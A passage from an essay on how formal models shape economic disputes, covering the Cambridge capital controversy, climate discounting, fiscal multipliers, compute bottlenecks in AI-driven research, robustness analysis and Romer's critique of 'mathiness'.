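At low interest rates only the amount of labour matters much, and *a* uses less. At middling rates *b* is cheaper, because it delays most of its wages until near the end. At very high rates, compound interest over three periods makes even *b*'s 2 early units expensive, and *a* is cheapest again. Economists call this return of a technique *reswitching*. (The rates look absurd, but a period can be any length. If it is ten years, the switches come at about 4 and 7 per cent a year.)

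Reswitching makes it impossible to rank the two techniques as suited to low or high interest rates. The example also contradicts the second parable directly. Suppose a firm starts one batch and sells one batch every period, and values its unfinished batches at the wages spent on them plus interest. At an interest rate of 100 per cent, a firm using *a* has just paid 7 in wages for a new batch and holds another worth 14, which makes 21 of capital for 7 workers, or 3 each. A firm using *b* holds three batches, worth 2, 4 and 14, which makes 20 for 8 workers, or 2.5 each. As the interest rate falls below 100 per cent, firms change from *a* to *b*. Capital per worker falls from 3 to 2.5, and output per worker falls from a seventh of a unit to an eighth. According to the parable, both should rise. This is called *capital-reversing*. At the other switch, at 50 per cent, both do rise.

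### How the losing side came to concede

Robinson and her colleague David Champernowne had come across such cases in the early 1950s, but she treated them as curiosities. Sraffa explained their importance in a short book in 1960. Solow had written in the mid-1950s that economists could combine different capital goods into a single quantity only in "very special cases".

In 1962 Samuelson tried to show that an economy with many kinds of machines can behave exactly as if it had one kind of capital. His proof assumes that making a machine takes the same proportions of machinery and labour as making the consumer goods that the machine produces. *Capital Theory Debates* (Lazzarini 2008) describes the objection that Pierangelo Garegnani raised with Samuelson at MIT in 1961–62 and published in 1970. Two goods made with the same proportions of machinery and labour differ only in name, so Samuelson's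 proof covers only an economy that in effect has one good. The relative price of the two goods never changes with the interest rate, so reswitching can't happen.

David Levhari then took up a conjecture of Samuelson's. In 1965 he published a theorem that reswitching could happen in a single industry but not in a whole economy where every good is needed, directly or indirectly, to make every other. One step of his proof relied on the claim that, given any two techniques for running the economy, one must need at least as much of every input as the other for some mix of industries. This claim is false. Suppose one technique uses more coal and less steel than the other in every industry. Then it does so for any mix of industries, and neither technique needs at least as much of every input.

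Luigi Pasinetti presented a counterexample in Rome the same year, and in 1966 the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* printed a set of refutations. Solow had also spotted the false step, and three of the contributors credited him with it. Levhari and Samuelson withdrew the theorem in a joint note in the same issue, "The Nonswitching Theorem Is False".

In his summing-up, Samuelson granted that the old story, in which a lower interest rate always brings more mechanized production, "cannot be universally valid", and he thanked the critics by name. He reminded anyone nostalgic for the parables that "scholars are not born to live an easy existence". Charles Ferguson, who wrote a book defending neoclassical theory, agreed in 1969 that the criticism was valid in theory but said the real question was empirical. Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura (2024) collect these statements and several similar ones in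 *On the survival of a flawed theory of capital*.

The formal argument did what Leibniz had hoped for. The false theorem lasted about a year before economists on both sides found the mistake, and those who had most wanted it to be true said it was false. It's hard to imagine that happening if Levhari had argued in prose, since nobody could have pointed to the line where his argument failed.

Neoclassical theorists then fell back on general equilibrium, the theory of Arrow and Debreu, in which each kind of machine is a separate good with its own price and its own marginal product. That theory has no *K*, so nobody has to say what *K* is measured in. Frank Hahn, one of its leading defenders, argued that the critics had attacked only a simplified version for students. But falling back on general equilibrium meant giving up the parables' disputed claim that an input is cheaper in an economy that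 has more of it. Christopher Bliss, whose 1975 book most economists took as the definitive work on capital theory, found no support for that claim in general equilibrium.

### Why the production function came back

Aggregate production functions fell out of favour in the 1970s and came back in the 1980s with two new lines of research. Real business cycle theorists explain booms and slumps as the responses of rational households and firms to shocks, such as changes in productivity. They wanted their account of the cycle to be consistent with long-run growth, and the standard growth model was Solow's, which treats capital as a single quantity, *K*. New growth theorists, who try to explain technical progress within the model, used aggregate functions too. Models with many capital goods are much harder to solve. In 2018, Baqaee and Farhi called the aggregate production function "pervasive in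 macroeconomics". Their paper derives new conditions for adding up inputs and relates them to the Cambridge dispute, so mainstream economists have not completely forgotten it.

The question of logic was therefore settled, but the wider dispute over whether the scarcity of capital explains the return to it was dropped. Robinson and Sraffa both died in 1983. Macroeconomists still teach students to write *K* for capital, and the critics' successors still argue against the practice in journals such as the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*.

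Solow carried on using the aggregate production function because, in his view, the critics had refuted a claim he did not believe. In 1966 he wrote that he had never thought the function could be rigorously justified. He saw it as either an "illuminating parable" or a device for handling data, and he would use it as long as it gave good empirical results.

Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura reply that good results are too easy to get, because of an accounting identity that several economists had pointed out. Suppose that workers receive 70 per cent of the value of output *Y*, for whatever reason, and the owners of capital receive 30 per cent. If the wage is *w* and the rate of profit is *r*, then *wL* = 0.7*Y* and *rK* = 0.3*Y*. Since *Y* = *Y*<sup>0.7</sup> × *Y*<sup>0.3</sup>, it follows that

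*Y* = (*wL*/0.7)<sup>0.7</sup> × (*rK*/0.3)<sup>0.3</sup>.

This has the form of the most popular production function in economics, *Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>0.7</sup> × *K*<sup>0.3</sup>, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted to American data in 1928. *A* combines the wage, the profit rate and some constants. The function will fit the data well if the shares are stable and *A* changes smoothly, whatever the technology is like. Solow once said that nobody would be discussing aggregate production functions if Douglas had found labour's share to be 25 per cent and capital's 75. By this algebra, Douglas could have found those shares only if workers had actually received a quarter of output.

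A good fit is therefore weak evidence. Solow said his own best-known calculation, from 1957, was "in no sense a test" of production functions or marginal productivity. He assumed the function and used it to interpret the data. The simple model does make one prediction that data could easily contradict: countries with more capital per worker should have lower returns on capital. Cohen and Harcourt report that they don't, and that some of the new growth theory came out of this failure. Defenders can reply that rich countries also have better technology and more educated workers, but then the simple model needs extra factors to explain the data that could test it. Convenience is still a reason to use the model, and perhaps a good one for rough estimates, but it doesn't answer Robinson's question.

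Birner, in *The Cambridge Controversies in Capital Theory*, was puzzled that economists had proved a negative result beyond doubt and then ignored it. He blames the way both sides argued. In his account, after each new counterexample, the neoclassical economists looked for conditions under which the parables would still hold, while the critics looked for reasons to think those conditions unlikely. Neither side measured how often the conditions held in a real economy. Both became absorbed in one mathematical puzzle after another and lost sight of their original problem, which was how to model production that uses capital without circular reasoning.

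Birner exaggerates slightly in saying that nobody produced any real empirical argument. Economists looked for reswitching in Czechoslovak data in 1970 and in German data in 1976, though their methods were poor. But he is right about the main contributors, and some critics refused on principle to count cases. Sraffa held that a theoretical measure must be absolutely precise, so that any contradiction invalidates the theory. Robinson wrote that nothing could be more idle than to argue about whether reswitching is likely to be found in reality. Mark Blaug compared the critics to someone who learns that a car needs five tyres instead of four and decides to switch to an aeroplane. He thought the frequency of reswitching was the only thing worth arguing about.

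Cohen and Harcourt think three deeper disagreements were there from the start: what capital is, whether equilibrium models can describe change, and what justifies the income of people who own capital. On equilibrium, Robinson complained that economists compared still photographs of different economies and then ran them through a projector as if they were a film. The champagne example has this limitation too. The algebra compares an economy where the interest rate has always been 40 per cent with one where it has always been 80. It doesn't describe how firms would switch techniques or what would happen to the brandy already in the casks. Robinson thought this objection mattered far more than the theorem on which her side had won, and in 1975 she published a paper called "The Unimportance of Reswitching".

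Cohen and Harcourt believe that where the evidence was indecisive, ideology helped to determine how each economist interpreted the result. Paul Romer has since accused Robinson of arguing from politics. Birner rejects the ideological explanation because everyone used the same models and the same kinds of argument. That doesn't follow, because sharing models explains why the two sides agreed on the theorem, but they still disagreed about what it meant for economics. The critics thought it refuted the theory of distribution, while Solow took it as a warning about a useful approximation, and no step in Samuelson's example supports one reading over the other. The critics also had no rival model that most economists wanted to use, and Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura add that the mainstream had become so large a majority that it felt no need to answer them.

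### How often does it happen?

Economists have now made the measurements that Birner found missing. They usually use input-output tables, which record how much each industry in a country buys from every other industry to make a unit of its own product. Earlier researchers found no reswitching, but they compared only complete tables with each other. Han and Schefold (2005), in *An Empirical Investigation of Paradoxes*, took 32 tables from nine rich countries, for years between 1968 and 1990, and compared them in 496 pairs. Within each pair, every industry could use the method from either table, so an economy could combine German steelmaking with Canadian farming. With 33 industries and two methods for each, a pair allows more than eight billion combinations. Han and Schefold used linear programming to find the cheapest one at each rate of profit, which in these models is the same as the interest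 rate.

They found one case of reswitching. When they compared Germany and Canada in 1990, the Canadian method of making rubber and plastic products was cheapest at profit rates up to 64 per cent, the German method from 65 to 69 per cent, and the Canadian method again at 70. No real economy has profit rates like these. They come out so high partly because the tables leave out long-lived machinery. Capital-reversing was more common, occurring at 60 of the 4,389 points where an industry changed its method, or about 1.4 per cent. (The figure of 3.65 per cent in the paper's summary also includes cases where an industry turned to a method that used less labour although wages had fallen.)

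Zambelli (2018), in *The aggregate production function is NOT neoclassical*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Using data for thirty countries, Zambelli calculated total output, capital and labour, and found that the neoclassical claims did not hold. Vienneau (2021), a blogger who writes about Sraffa, puts the failure rate at about 60 per cent and suggests that this is compatible with the low counts of reswitching because the value of capital can change even when no firm changes its technique. In the champagne example, a firm using *a* has 2 units of capital per worker at an interest rate of zero and 2.5 at 50 per cent, although its casks are the same. Han and Schefold counted only changes of method, whereas Zambelli's measure also includes these revaluations. When Jakob Kalb re-examined Zambelli's results in 2022 and counted only capital-reversing, he got less than 2 per cent.

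So the answer depends on which claim the data are supposed to test. These tables fit well with the claim that firms usually adopt methods with more capital per worker when interest rates fall, but poorly with the claim that the total value of capital behaves like an amount of some physical substance. The tables are crude, since they treat whole industries as single products and assume that any country could adopt another's methods.

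In *The rarity of reswitching explained*, Schefold (2023) has since tried to prove that the low counts should be expected. Under his assumptions, the probability that a new method leads to reswitching tends to zero as the number of industries grows. He assumes, among other things, that the possible new methods are spread evenly over all the combinations of inputs that would cost the same as the old method. Fabio Petri, who thinks reswitching is much more likely, objects that new methods usually resemble the ones they replace, as when a baker buys a better oven but still uses flour.

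Schefold, who works in Sraffa's tradition, had once expected reswitching to be frequent. He writes that he and Han set out to show this from data and found the opposite. This is the clearest change of mind in the later history of the controversy, and it came from counting cases. But he did not come to defend marginal productivity. He and the mathematician Götz Kersting estimated how many of the available techniques would be the cheapest at some rate of profit. If there are *s* techniques, the expected number is at most the natural logarithm of *s*, which is about 14 for a million techniques. Only one or two of these matter at realistic profit rates. Schefold argues that if firms have so little reason to change their methods when interest rates change, the scarcity of capital can't determine its return.

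## When disagreement moves into assumptions and parameters

Economists on both sides of the capital controversy accepted the same algebra but kept disagreeing about what it meant. In many policy disputes, people accept the algebra but argue about which numbers to put into it. The model then shifts the dispute to the numbers without ending it, which can still help if the numbers are easier to argue about than the original question.

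### Discounting climate damage

In a 2006 report to the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for large, immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Most economists who had modelled the problem preferred small cuts at first and deeper ones later. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced the disagreement mainly to the discount rate, the annual rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones.

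Economists often derive the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. Pure time preference, *δ*, is the rate at which society discounts people's well-being merely because it comes later, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2.

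The formula combines two reasons for giving less weight to a dollar that arrives in *t* years. The delay itself multiplies the dollar's weight by *e*<sup>−*δt*</sup>. People will also be *e*<sup>*gt*</sup> times as rich by then, which multiplies the weight by *e*<sup>−*ηgt*</sup>. Together these give *e*<sup>−(*δ* + *ηg*)*t*</sup>, which is discounting at the rate *δ* + *ηg*.

Stern used 0.1 per cent for *δ*, 1 for *η* and 1.3 per cent for *g*, so his rate was 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, used 1.5 per cent for *δ* and 2 for *η*, which gives a rate of 5.5 per cent if growth is 2 per cent. Damage of $1 trillion in a hundred years is worth about $247 billion today at Stern's rate and about $4 billion at Nordhaus's. A government that follows Stern should therefore pay up to sixty times as much to prevent the same damage.

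Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that Stern's conclusions depend on combining a near-zero *δ* with a particular assumption about utility. We can use the formula to work out how much each term contributes to the disagreement. The two values of *δ* differ by 1.4 percentage points, which over a century accounts for a factor of only about 4. The other factor of 15 comes from *ηg*, which is 1.3 per cent for Stern and 4 per cent for Nordhaus. Whether future people matter less is therefore the smaller part of the disagreement.

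Weitzman also found that Stern's choice of *η* makes growth irrelevant to whether it is worth giving up 1 per cent of world output now to avoid losing 5 per cent of it in a century. The ratio of benefit to cost is 5 × *e*<sup>100(*g* − *r*)</sup>. Stern set *η* to 1, which makes *r* − *g* equal to *δ*. With Stern's *δ*, the ratio is about 4.5. Weitzman guessed that most economists would accept 2 per cent for *δ*, 2 per cent for *g* and 2 for *η*. With those values the ratio is about a tenth, far too low to justify the sacrifice.

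Splitting the rate into its parts made the dispute clearer. Forecasters can estimate growth, but *δ* is at least as hard to settle as the original question. Stern set *δ* close to zero because he held that all generations count equally, whereas Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns that people can actually get on their investments. No measurement of those returns could refute Stern, because he wasn't trying to describe them. Weitzman thought Stern's rate was too low but suspected that Stern might be right to want strong action. He thought the important question was how much insurance to buy against a small chance of ruin. That moves the dispute again, to the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

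### What the experts said when asked about each part

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting. They asked them for a value for each term of the Ramsey formula, the discount rate they would recommend for long-term public projects, and the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. The 185 who answered with numbers recommended rates from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2. But 77 per cent of them found 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

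Stern and Nordhaus had therefore made the profession look more divided than it was. Only 9 per cent of the economists recommended a rate as high as 4.5 per cent, which Drupp and colleagues give as Nordhaus's long-term rate. (The formula yields it if growth slows to 1.5 per cent.) Another 30 per cent recommended Stern's rate or a lower one. If economists are arguing about rates between 1 and 3 per cent, the trillion dollars of damage is worth between $50 billion and $368 billion today. That range is still large, but it is sevenfold rather than sixtyfold.

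The economists did not reach this agreement by applying the formula. Drupp and colleagues put each respondent's own values for *δ*, *η* and *g* into it and compared the result with the rate that person had recommended. The two matched for only 36 people. On average the formula gave 3.5 per cent, while the respondents recommended 2.3. Many explained that they had allowed for things the formula leaves out, such as uncertain growth or the increasing scarcity of unspoilt nature. The textbook correction for uncertain growth is too small to explain the gap. It subtracts ½*η*(*η* + 1)*σ*², where *σ* measures how much growth varies. If *η* is 1 and *σ* is 3.6 per cent, that comes to 0.13 of a percentage point.

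These experts agreed more about the answer than about how to derive it, which is surprising if you expect people to agree on premises before they agree on what follows from them. The survey does not show that anyone changed their mind, because it collected only one set of answers from each person. It may have revealed an existing agreement, partly because the experts could say which rates they would accept as well as which they preferred.

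Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. The philosophers' mean recommendation was 2.27 per cent, the same as the economists', and all but one of those who gave a range would accept 2 per cent. But the median philosopher gave less weight to when people live (a *δ* of 0.075 per cent, against the median economist's 0.5 per cent) and more weight to how rich they are (an *η* of 1.25, against 1). With growth of 1.6 per cent, these differences almost cancel, giving a discount rate of 2.08 per cent for the philosopher and 2.1 per cent for the economist.

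The philosophers' half of this evidence is thin. Of 46 philosophers, 29 replied, 15 gave numbers and 11 gave a discount rate. Several were unhappy about reducing the ethics to parameters at all. One wanted *η* to be 0 where the present generation wrongfully harms future people, and 1.5 otherwise, which the formula cannot represent. Although the median answers agreed, individual answers varied a good deal. When Nesje and colleagues ran an updated version of Nordhaus's model with the philosophers' median *δ* and median *η*, the cost to society of each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $219. No philosopher in the sample held that pair of values. When they ran the model separately for each philosopher and took the median of the results, the cost was $112.

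For a government that needs a discount rate, the dispute is now narrow enough to manage. Philosophers and economists still disagree about what we owe to people who don't yet exist, but this doesn't affect the rate as long as their differences over *δ* and *η* cancel. If growth stopped, *ηg* would be zero and the discount rate would equal *δ*, so differences over *η* could no longer offset differences over *δ*.

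### Models that decide the multiplier in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments spent heavily to revive their economies, and economists disagreed about how much it helped. They measure the effect with the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending. If the multiplier is above 1, private spending rises too, while a multiplier below 1 means that government purchases partly displace private ones.

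Leeper, Traum and Walker (2017), in *Clearing Up the Fiscal Multiplier Morass*, examined how much an economist's choice of model determines the size of the multiplier. They took several standard models of the economy and gave each parameter a range of plausible values. Then they drew 20,000 sets of values at random, calculated the multiplier for each set, and counted how often it exceeded 1. They did this before fitting the models to economic data, so the counts reflect only the models and the ranges.

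The simplest model has flexible prices. People in it expect to pay for government spending through higher taxes, so they feel poorer, consume less and work more. Output rises, but by less than the government spends. In the other models, prices and wages change slowly, so firms respond to new orders by producing more. One version adds households that never save and so spend all their extra income. Two others let government spending affect how much people want to consume. Public services might replace private purchases, as when a free clinic replaces visits to a private doctor, or encourage them, as when safer streets bring people out to restaurants.

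Leeper and colleagues ran the models in which prices adjust slowly under two kinds of policy. An active central bank raises interest rates sharply against inflation, while the government adjusts its budget to keep its debt stable. A passive central bank reacts weakly to inflation, while the government does little to stabilize its debt. The table gives the chance of a multiplier above 1, immediately and over ten years. The figures for a passive central bank assume long-term government debt.

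| Model | Active bank, immediately | Active bank, ten years | Passive bank, immediately | Passive bank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prices (no separate policies) | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Slow prices and wages | 11% | 1% | 96% | 68% |
| The same, with households that don't save | 58% | 3% | 100% | 76% |
| The same as the second row, but public spending replaces private | 0% | 0% | 23% | 44% |
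| The same as the second row, but public spending encourages private | 84% | 29% | 100% | 86% |

An economist who fits the flexible-price model to any data set will find a multiplier below 1. Someone who adds non-saving households and a passive central bank will almost certainly find a large immediate effect. Each could publish a careful estimate and believe that it came from the data. The 2011 version of *Clearing Up the Fiscal Multiplier Morass* concluded that such results reveal less about the data than "about the lenses through which researchers choose to interpret data".

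Leeper and colleagues then chose a model that could produce either large or small multipliers and fitted it to American data from 1955 onwards. The data narrowed the range a great deal. The immediate multiplier came out at about 1.3 under both kinds of policy. Over ten years it was between 1.5 and 1.9 with a passive central bank, but only between 0.1 and 0.4 with an active one. (These are ranges with a 90 per cent probability, given the model.)

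So within this model the short-run dispute largely disappears, and the long-run dispute becomes one about which kind of policy the United States has had. The data did not settle that question. Over the whole period to 2014, the model with a passive central bank fitted better, by odds of roughly 3,000 to 1 if one takes the calculation literally. With data only to the end of 2007, the model with an active central bank fitted better, by about 60,000 to 1. Leeper and colleagues sensibly gave the two models equal weight.

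The new question still looks easier than the old one, because economists can read the central bank's minutes and check how interest rates moved with inflation. But they can't answer part of it, because the multiplier also depends on how people expect the government to deal with its debt many years later. The exercise also suggests that some economists who reported different multipliers were describing different circumstances and disagreed less than they thought. Economists can avoid these models by estimating multipliers more directly from data, but that involves other choices.

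### Computing power and the speed of AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, they might improve the algorithms they run on. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. Some people expect this loop to produce an "intelligence explosion" without any new chips. The main objection is that researchers must test ideas by running experiments, and experiments use computing power, or compute. If compute is limited, a million AI researchers might achieve little more than a thousand would.

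Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, restated the objection as a claim about one parameter. They combined research compute *K* and research labour *L* into a single quantity, effective research effort:

*F* = (*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>)<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

The weight *γ* measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and labour increases to 100 while compute stays fixed. If *σ* is 2, the exponent (*σ* − 1)/*σ* is ½, and research effort is *F* = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25. If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and *F* = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. A hundredfold increase in researchers therefore multiplies research effort by about 30 when *σ* is 2 and by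 about 2 when *σ* is 0.5. A millionfold increase would multiply it by about 250,000 when *σ* is 2, but when *σ* is 0.5, *F* stays below 2 however many researchers are added.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, how fast algorithms improve also depends on whether ideas get harder to find and on how much effort researchers waste by working in parallel. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as these two effects are not too strong. If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and algorithms could improve explosively only if each advance made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone would cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

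Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how AI companies responded to prices. If compute halves in price relative to researchers and companies respond by using four times as much of it per researcher, *σ* is 2. If they use the same amount per researcher, *σ* is 0. The data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The estimate was 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

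Then they changed the definition of *K*. If researchers need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, rather than compute as such, *K* should be research compute divided by the compute it takes to train a leading model. With this definition, the same data gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible under the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

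The answer reverses because it depends on the units of *K*, which Robinson had asked about. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if they were replacing researchers with compute. But leading models grew so fast that the price of a single large experiment rose faster than wages. If *K* is measured in experiments, companies spent a growing share on something whose relative price was rising, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

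Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of these companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Under the second definition, that assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices in another way. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moved the estimate from above 1 to below it.

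However, whether *σ* is above or below 1 may matter less than the argument suggests. With equal weights, the ceiling on research effort when *σ* is below 1 is 2<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup> times its starting level, which is 2 times when *σ* is 0.5 and about 270 times when it is 0.89. An AI company that could multiply its research effort by 270 without buying more chips would probably not consider itself held back. Two people who both put *σ* below 1 might therefore expect very different things, and one of them might expect much the same for years as someone who puts it above 1.

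Later work has added parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models, and allows a shortage of any of these, or of human labour or data, to slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and examines when AI can take over enough of them from humans to cause an intelligence explosion. It doesn't model shortages of experimental or training compute, so it could find an explosion possible without contradicting anyone who expects such shortages to prevent one.

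Even so, the dispute has usefully shifted to a factual question. The two estimates rest on different assumptions about how much researchers can learn about large models from experiments on small ones. If results from models a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, researchers have plenty of experiments to run, and better researchers might learn to make do with even smaller experiments. Companies could measure this by giving some teams less compute and seeing how much they slow down, and Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomized trials. Running such tests is easier than deciding from general principles whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

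### When a model can give any answer

Economists who study industries with a few large firms ran into an extreme version of this problem. In the 1970s and 1980s they rebuilt their field on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. In *Games Economists Play* (1989), the MIT economist Franklin Fisher argued that the new theorists had produced many examples of what can happen in such industries but had shown very little about what must happen. A theorist could derive almost any outcome by changing assumptions about who moves first or who knows what.

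A standard result about repeated games shows that a formal model can leave a wide range of outcomes possible. Suppose two firms sell the same product at an agreed price and split a monthly profit of 10 equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes nearly all of the 10 once, after which its rival sells at cost forever and neither firm earns anything. If a dollar next month is worth *d* dollars now, keeping to the agreed price is worth 5 + 5*d* + 5*d*² + …, or 5/(1 − *d*), to each firm. That is at least 10 whenever *d* is at least 0.5, so patient firms will keep to the price. The same argument works for any price between cost and what a monopolist would charge, because the threshold for *d* doesn't depend on the size of the profit. The theory therefore rules out none of these prices.

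Small changes in assumptions can also reverse advice to governments. In 1985 James Brander and Barbara Spencer used a model in which firms choose how much to produce, and showed that a country can gain by subsidizing an exporter that has a single foreign rival. A year later Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman let the firms choose prices instead, and found that the country should tax its exporter. Both derivations are valid. But real firms choose both prices and quantities, so deciding which model applies may be no easier than deciding whether to pay the subsidy.

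The best reply to Fisher's complaint comes from the population biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that scientists should study a problem with several models that each simplify the world differently. If the models all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Philosophers call this robustness analysis.

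Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued in 2010 that economists routinely change a model's assumptions to see whether its result still holds, and that this explains why they publish so many slight variations on the same model. Some assumptions describe the mechanism that the model's author believes in, while others are there only to make the equations solvable. Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one region makes the convenient but unrealistic assumption that a fixed fraction of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Other economists replaced this assumption with more ordinary transport costs and still got clusters, so the result did not depend on it.

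Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had already found a weakness in Levins's argument in 1993. If one of the models must be true, a result they all share must be true too. But if all of them are false, it isn't clear why their agreement should be evidence for the result, since they may share a mistake. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova made a similar objection to Kuorikoski and colleagues in 2011. Economists who vary a model usually change one or two assumptions and keep the rest, so the false assumptions in their models are far from independent. For example, if every model assumes that people plan perfectly for the future, we can't learn from the models' agreement what happens when people don't.

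Kuorikoski and colleagues had claimed less than this objection suggests. They thought that robustness makes people more confident that a mechanism would produce a result, but that evidence is needed to show whether the mechanism operates anywhere. Used in this limited way, the method helps with the disputes over multipliers and AI research. In every version of the slow-price model that Leeper and colleagues tried, a passive central bank made large multipliers more likely, so that conclusion doesn't depend on how households save or what they think of public services. The claim that AI companies can easily replace compute with researchers is not robust, because it no longer holds when *K* is defined differently.

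John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, applied the idea to Fisher's own field. He looked for predictions that hold for almost any reasonable game, rather than asking which game the firms in an industry were playing. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he argued that where firms compete mainly on price, a larger market has room for more firms, so the biggest firms' share of sales can become very small. Where they compete through advertising, each firm spends more as the market grows, which keeps newcomers out, so the biggest firms' share should stay above some minimum however large the market becomes. He compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries and found roughly this pattern. Sutton could test the theory this way because it rules out the biggest firms' share falling toward zero as a market with heavy advertising grows, even though it doesn't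 predict their exact share in any particular industry.

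## When the formal statement differs from the original question

Sutton could test his theory because its main terms, such as the size of a market and the biggest firms' share of sales, stood for things he could look up. Theorists don't always connect their terms to things they can observe. They may prove a theorem about a symbol, give the symbol an everyday name, and draw conclusions from the name. Checking the proof won't reveal the problem, because the proof can be correct even if those conclusions don't follow from it.

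### Mathiness

Paul Romer called this fault "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He argued that science may be the only social process that leads to broad agreement, and that tight links between words, symbols and measurements help it do so. His example is the word "capital" in Solow's growth theory, which refers to a variable in the equations, a figure in the national accounts, and machines and buildings anyone can see. In mathiness, the links between words and symbols are so loose that an author can prove one thing and assert another.

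Romer's complaint grew out of a dispute about how to model ideas. Once someone has designed a mobile phone, any number of factories can use the design at once. Doubling the factories, workers and materials would double the output of phones without a second design. So if every firm takes the market price as given, paying for them uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for the designer. Romer therefore prefers models in which inventors have some monopoly power. His opponents, who included the Nobel laureates Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott, kept the price-taking assumption, which Romer thinks forces them to treat inventions as accidents.

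In 2010 Ellen McGrattan and Prescott published a model with a new input called "location". A company can use its know-how in many locations at once, so a country with more of them produces more. Romer objects that location has no unit and that the word refers to nothing observable. McGrattan and Prescott assume that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. In the model, a country can therefore raise its output by adding residents who don't work, such as young children and pensioners, though the equations include no mechanism for this. A defender could reasonably say that population is a rough proxy for the number of places where a company might open a branch, but testing that would require a definition of a place.

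Romer's other main example depends on the order of two limits. In 2014, Lucas and Benjamin Moll published a model in which an economy grows because people meet and copy better ideas. They proved that the growth rate settles at a positive number *γ* if knowledge has no upper limit at the start, so that there is always someone further ahead to copy. Because that assumption is hard to believe, they offered an alternative they called "observationally equivalent", in which knowledge starts out limited but new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low rate *β*.

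A made-up formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose that growth at date *T* is *γ* × *βT*/(1 + *βT*). For any positive *β*, however small, growth approaches *γ* as *T* increases, because *βT* eventually becomes huge. But at any given date, growth approaches 0 as *β* shrinks. After 200 years with *β* at one in a million, it is 0.02 per cent of *γ*. So letting *T* go to infinity first gives *γ*, and letting *β* go to zero first gives 0. Lucas and Moll used the first order. But people observe an economy at a particular date, and in this one they would see almost no growth. The theorem about the original version still holds, since the mistake is in two words of the English text.

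Romer reports that he and others told Lucas and Moll about the problem, and that the *Journal of Political Economy* published the passage anyway. He also points to a 2009 proof by Lucas that requires *α* to be smaller than *γ*, although an equation on the same page implies that *α* = *γ* + *δ*, with *δ* positive. Romer considers this an honest slip, but he was worried that no colleague, referee or editor caught it before publication. Levhari's opponents in the capital controversy, by contrast, had checked his proof line by line. Romer feared that economics was becoming like a used-car market where buyers can't spot the bad cars. Readers who have wasted time on mathiness stop trusting any paper with equations, and theorists then have no reason to do careful work.

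Romer says growth theorists had made no progress towards agreement about the economics of ideas for roughly two decades. In his blog post *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, he calls persistent disagreement a sign that some participants are not committed to the norms of science. That inference is too quick, because economists could disagree in good faith about the fiscal multiplier, for example, when the data didn't settle which model was right. Romer is also a party to the dispute he describes, and nearly all the loose wording he identifies comes from the other side. He seems to be right about both passages, but he doesn't show that they kept growth theorists from agreeing, since an economist could correct them and still believe in price-taking.

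Romer is least convincing on Joan Robinson, whose campaign against *K*, the quantity of capital, he dismisses as academic politics. She asked what unit *K* is measured in, the same question Romer asks about location, and Samuelson conceded the theorem that came out of her side's work. National accountants publish a figure for capital, as Romer says, but they calculate it by adding up money values, which is what she objected to.

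### Chameleon models

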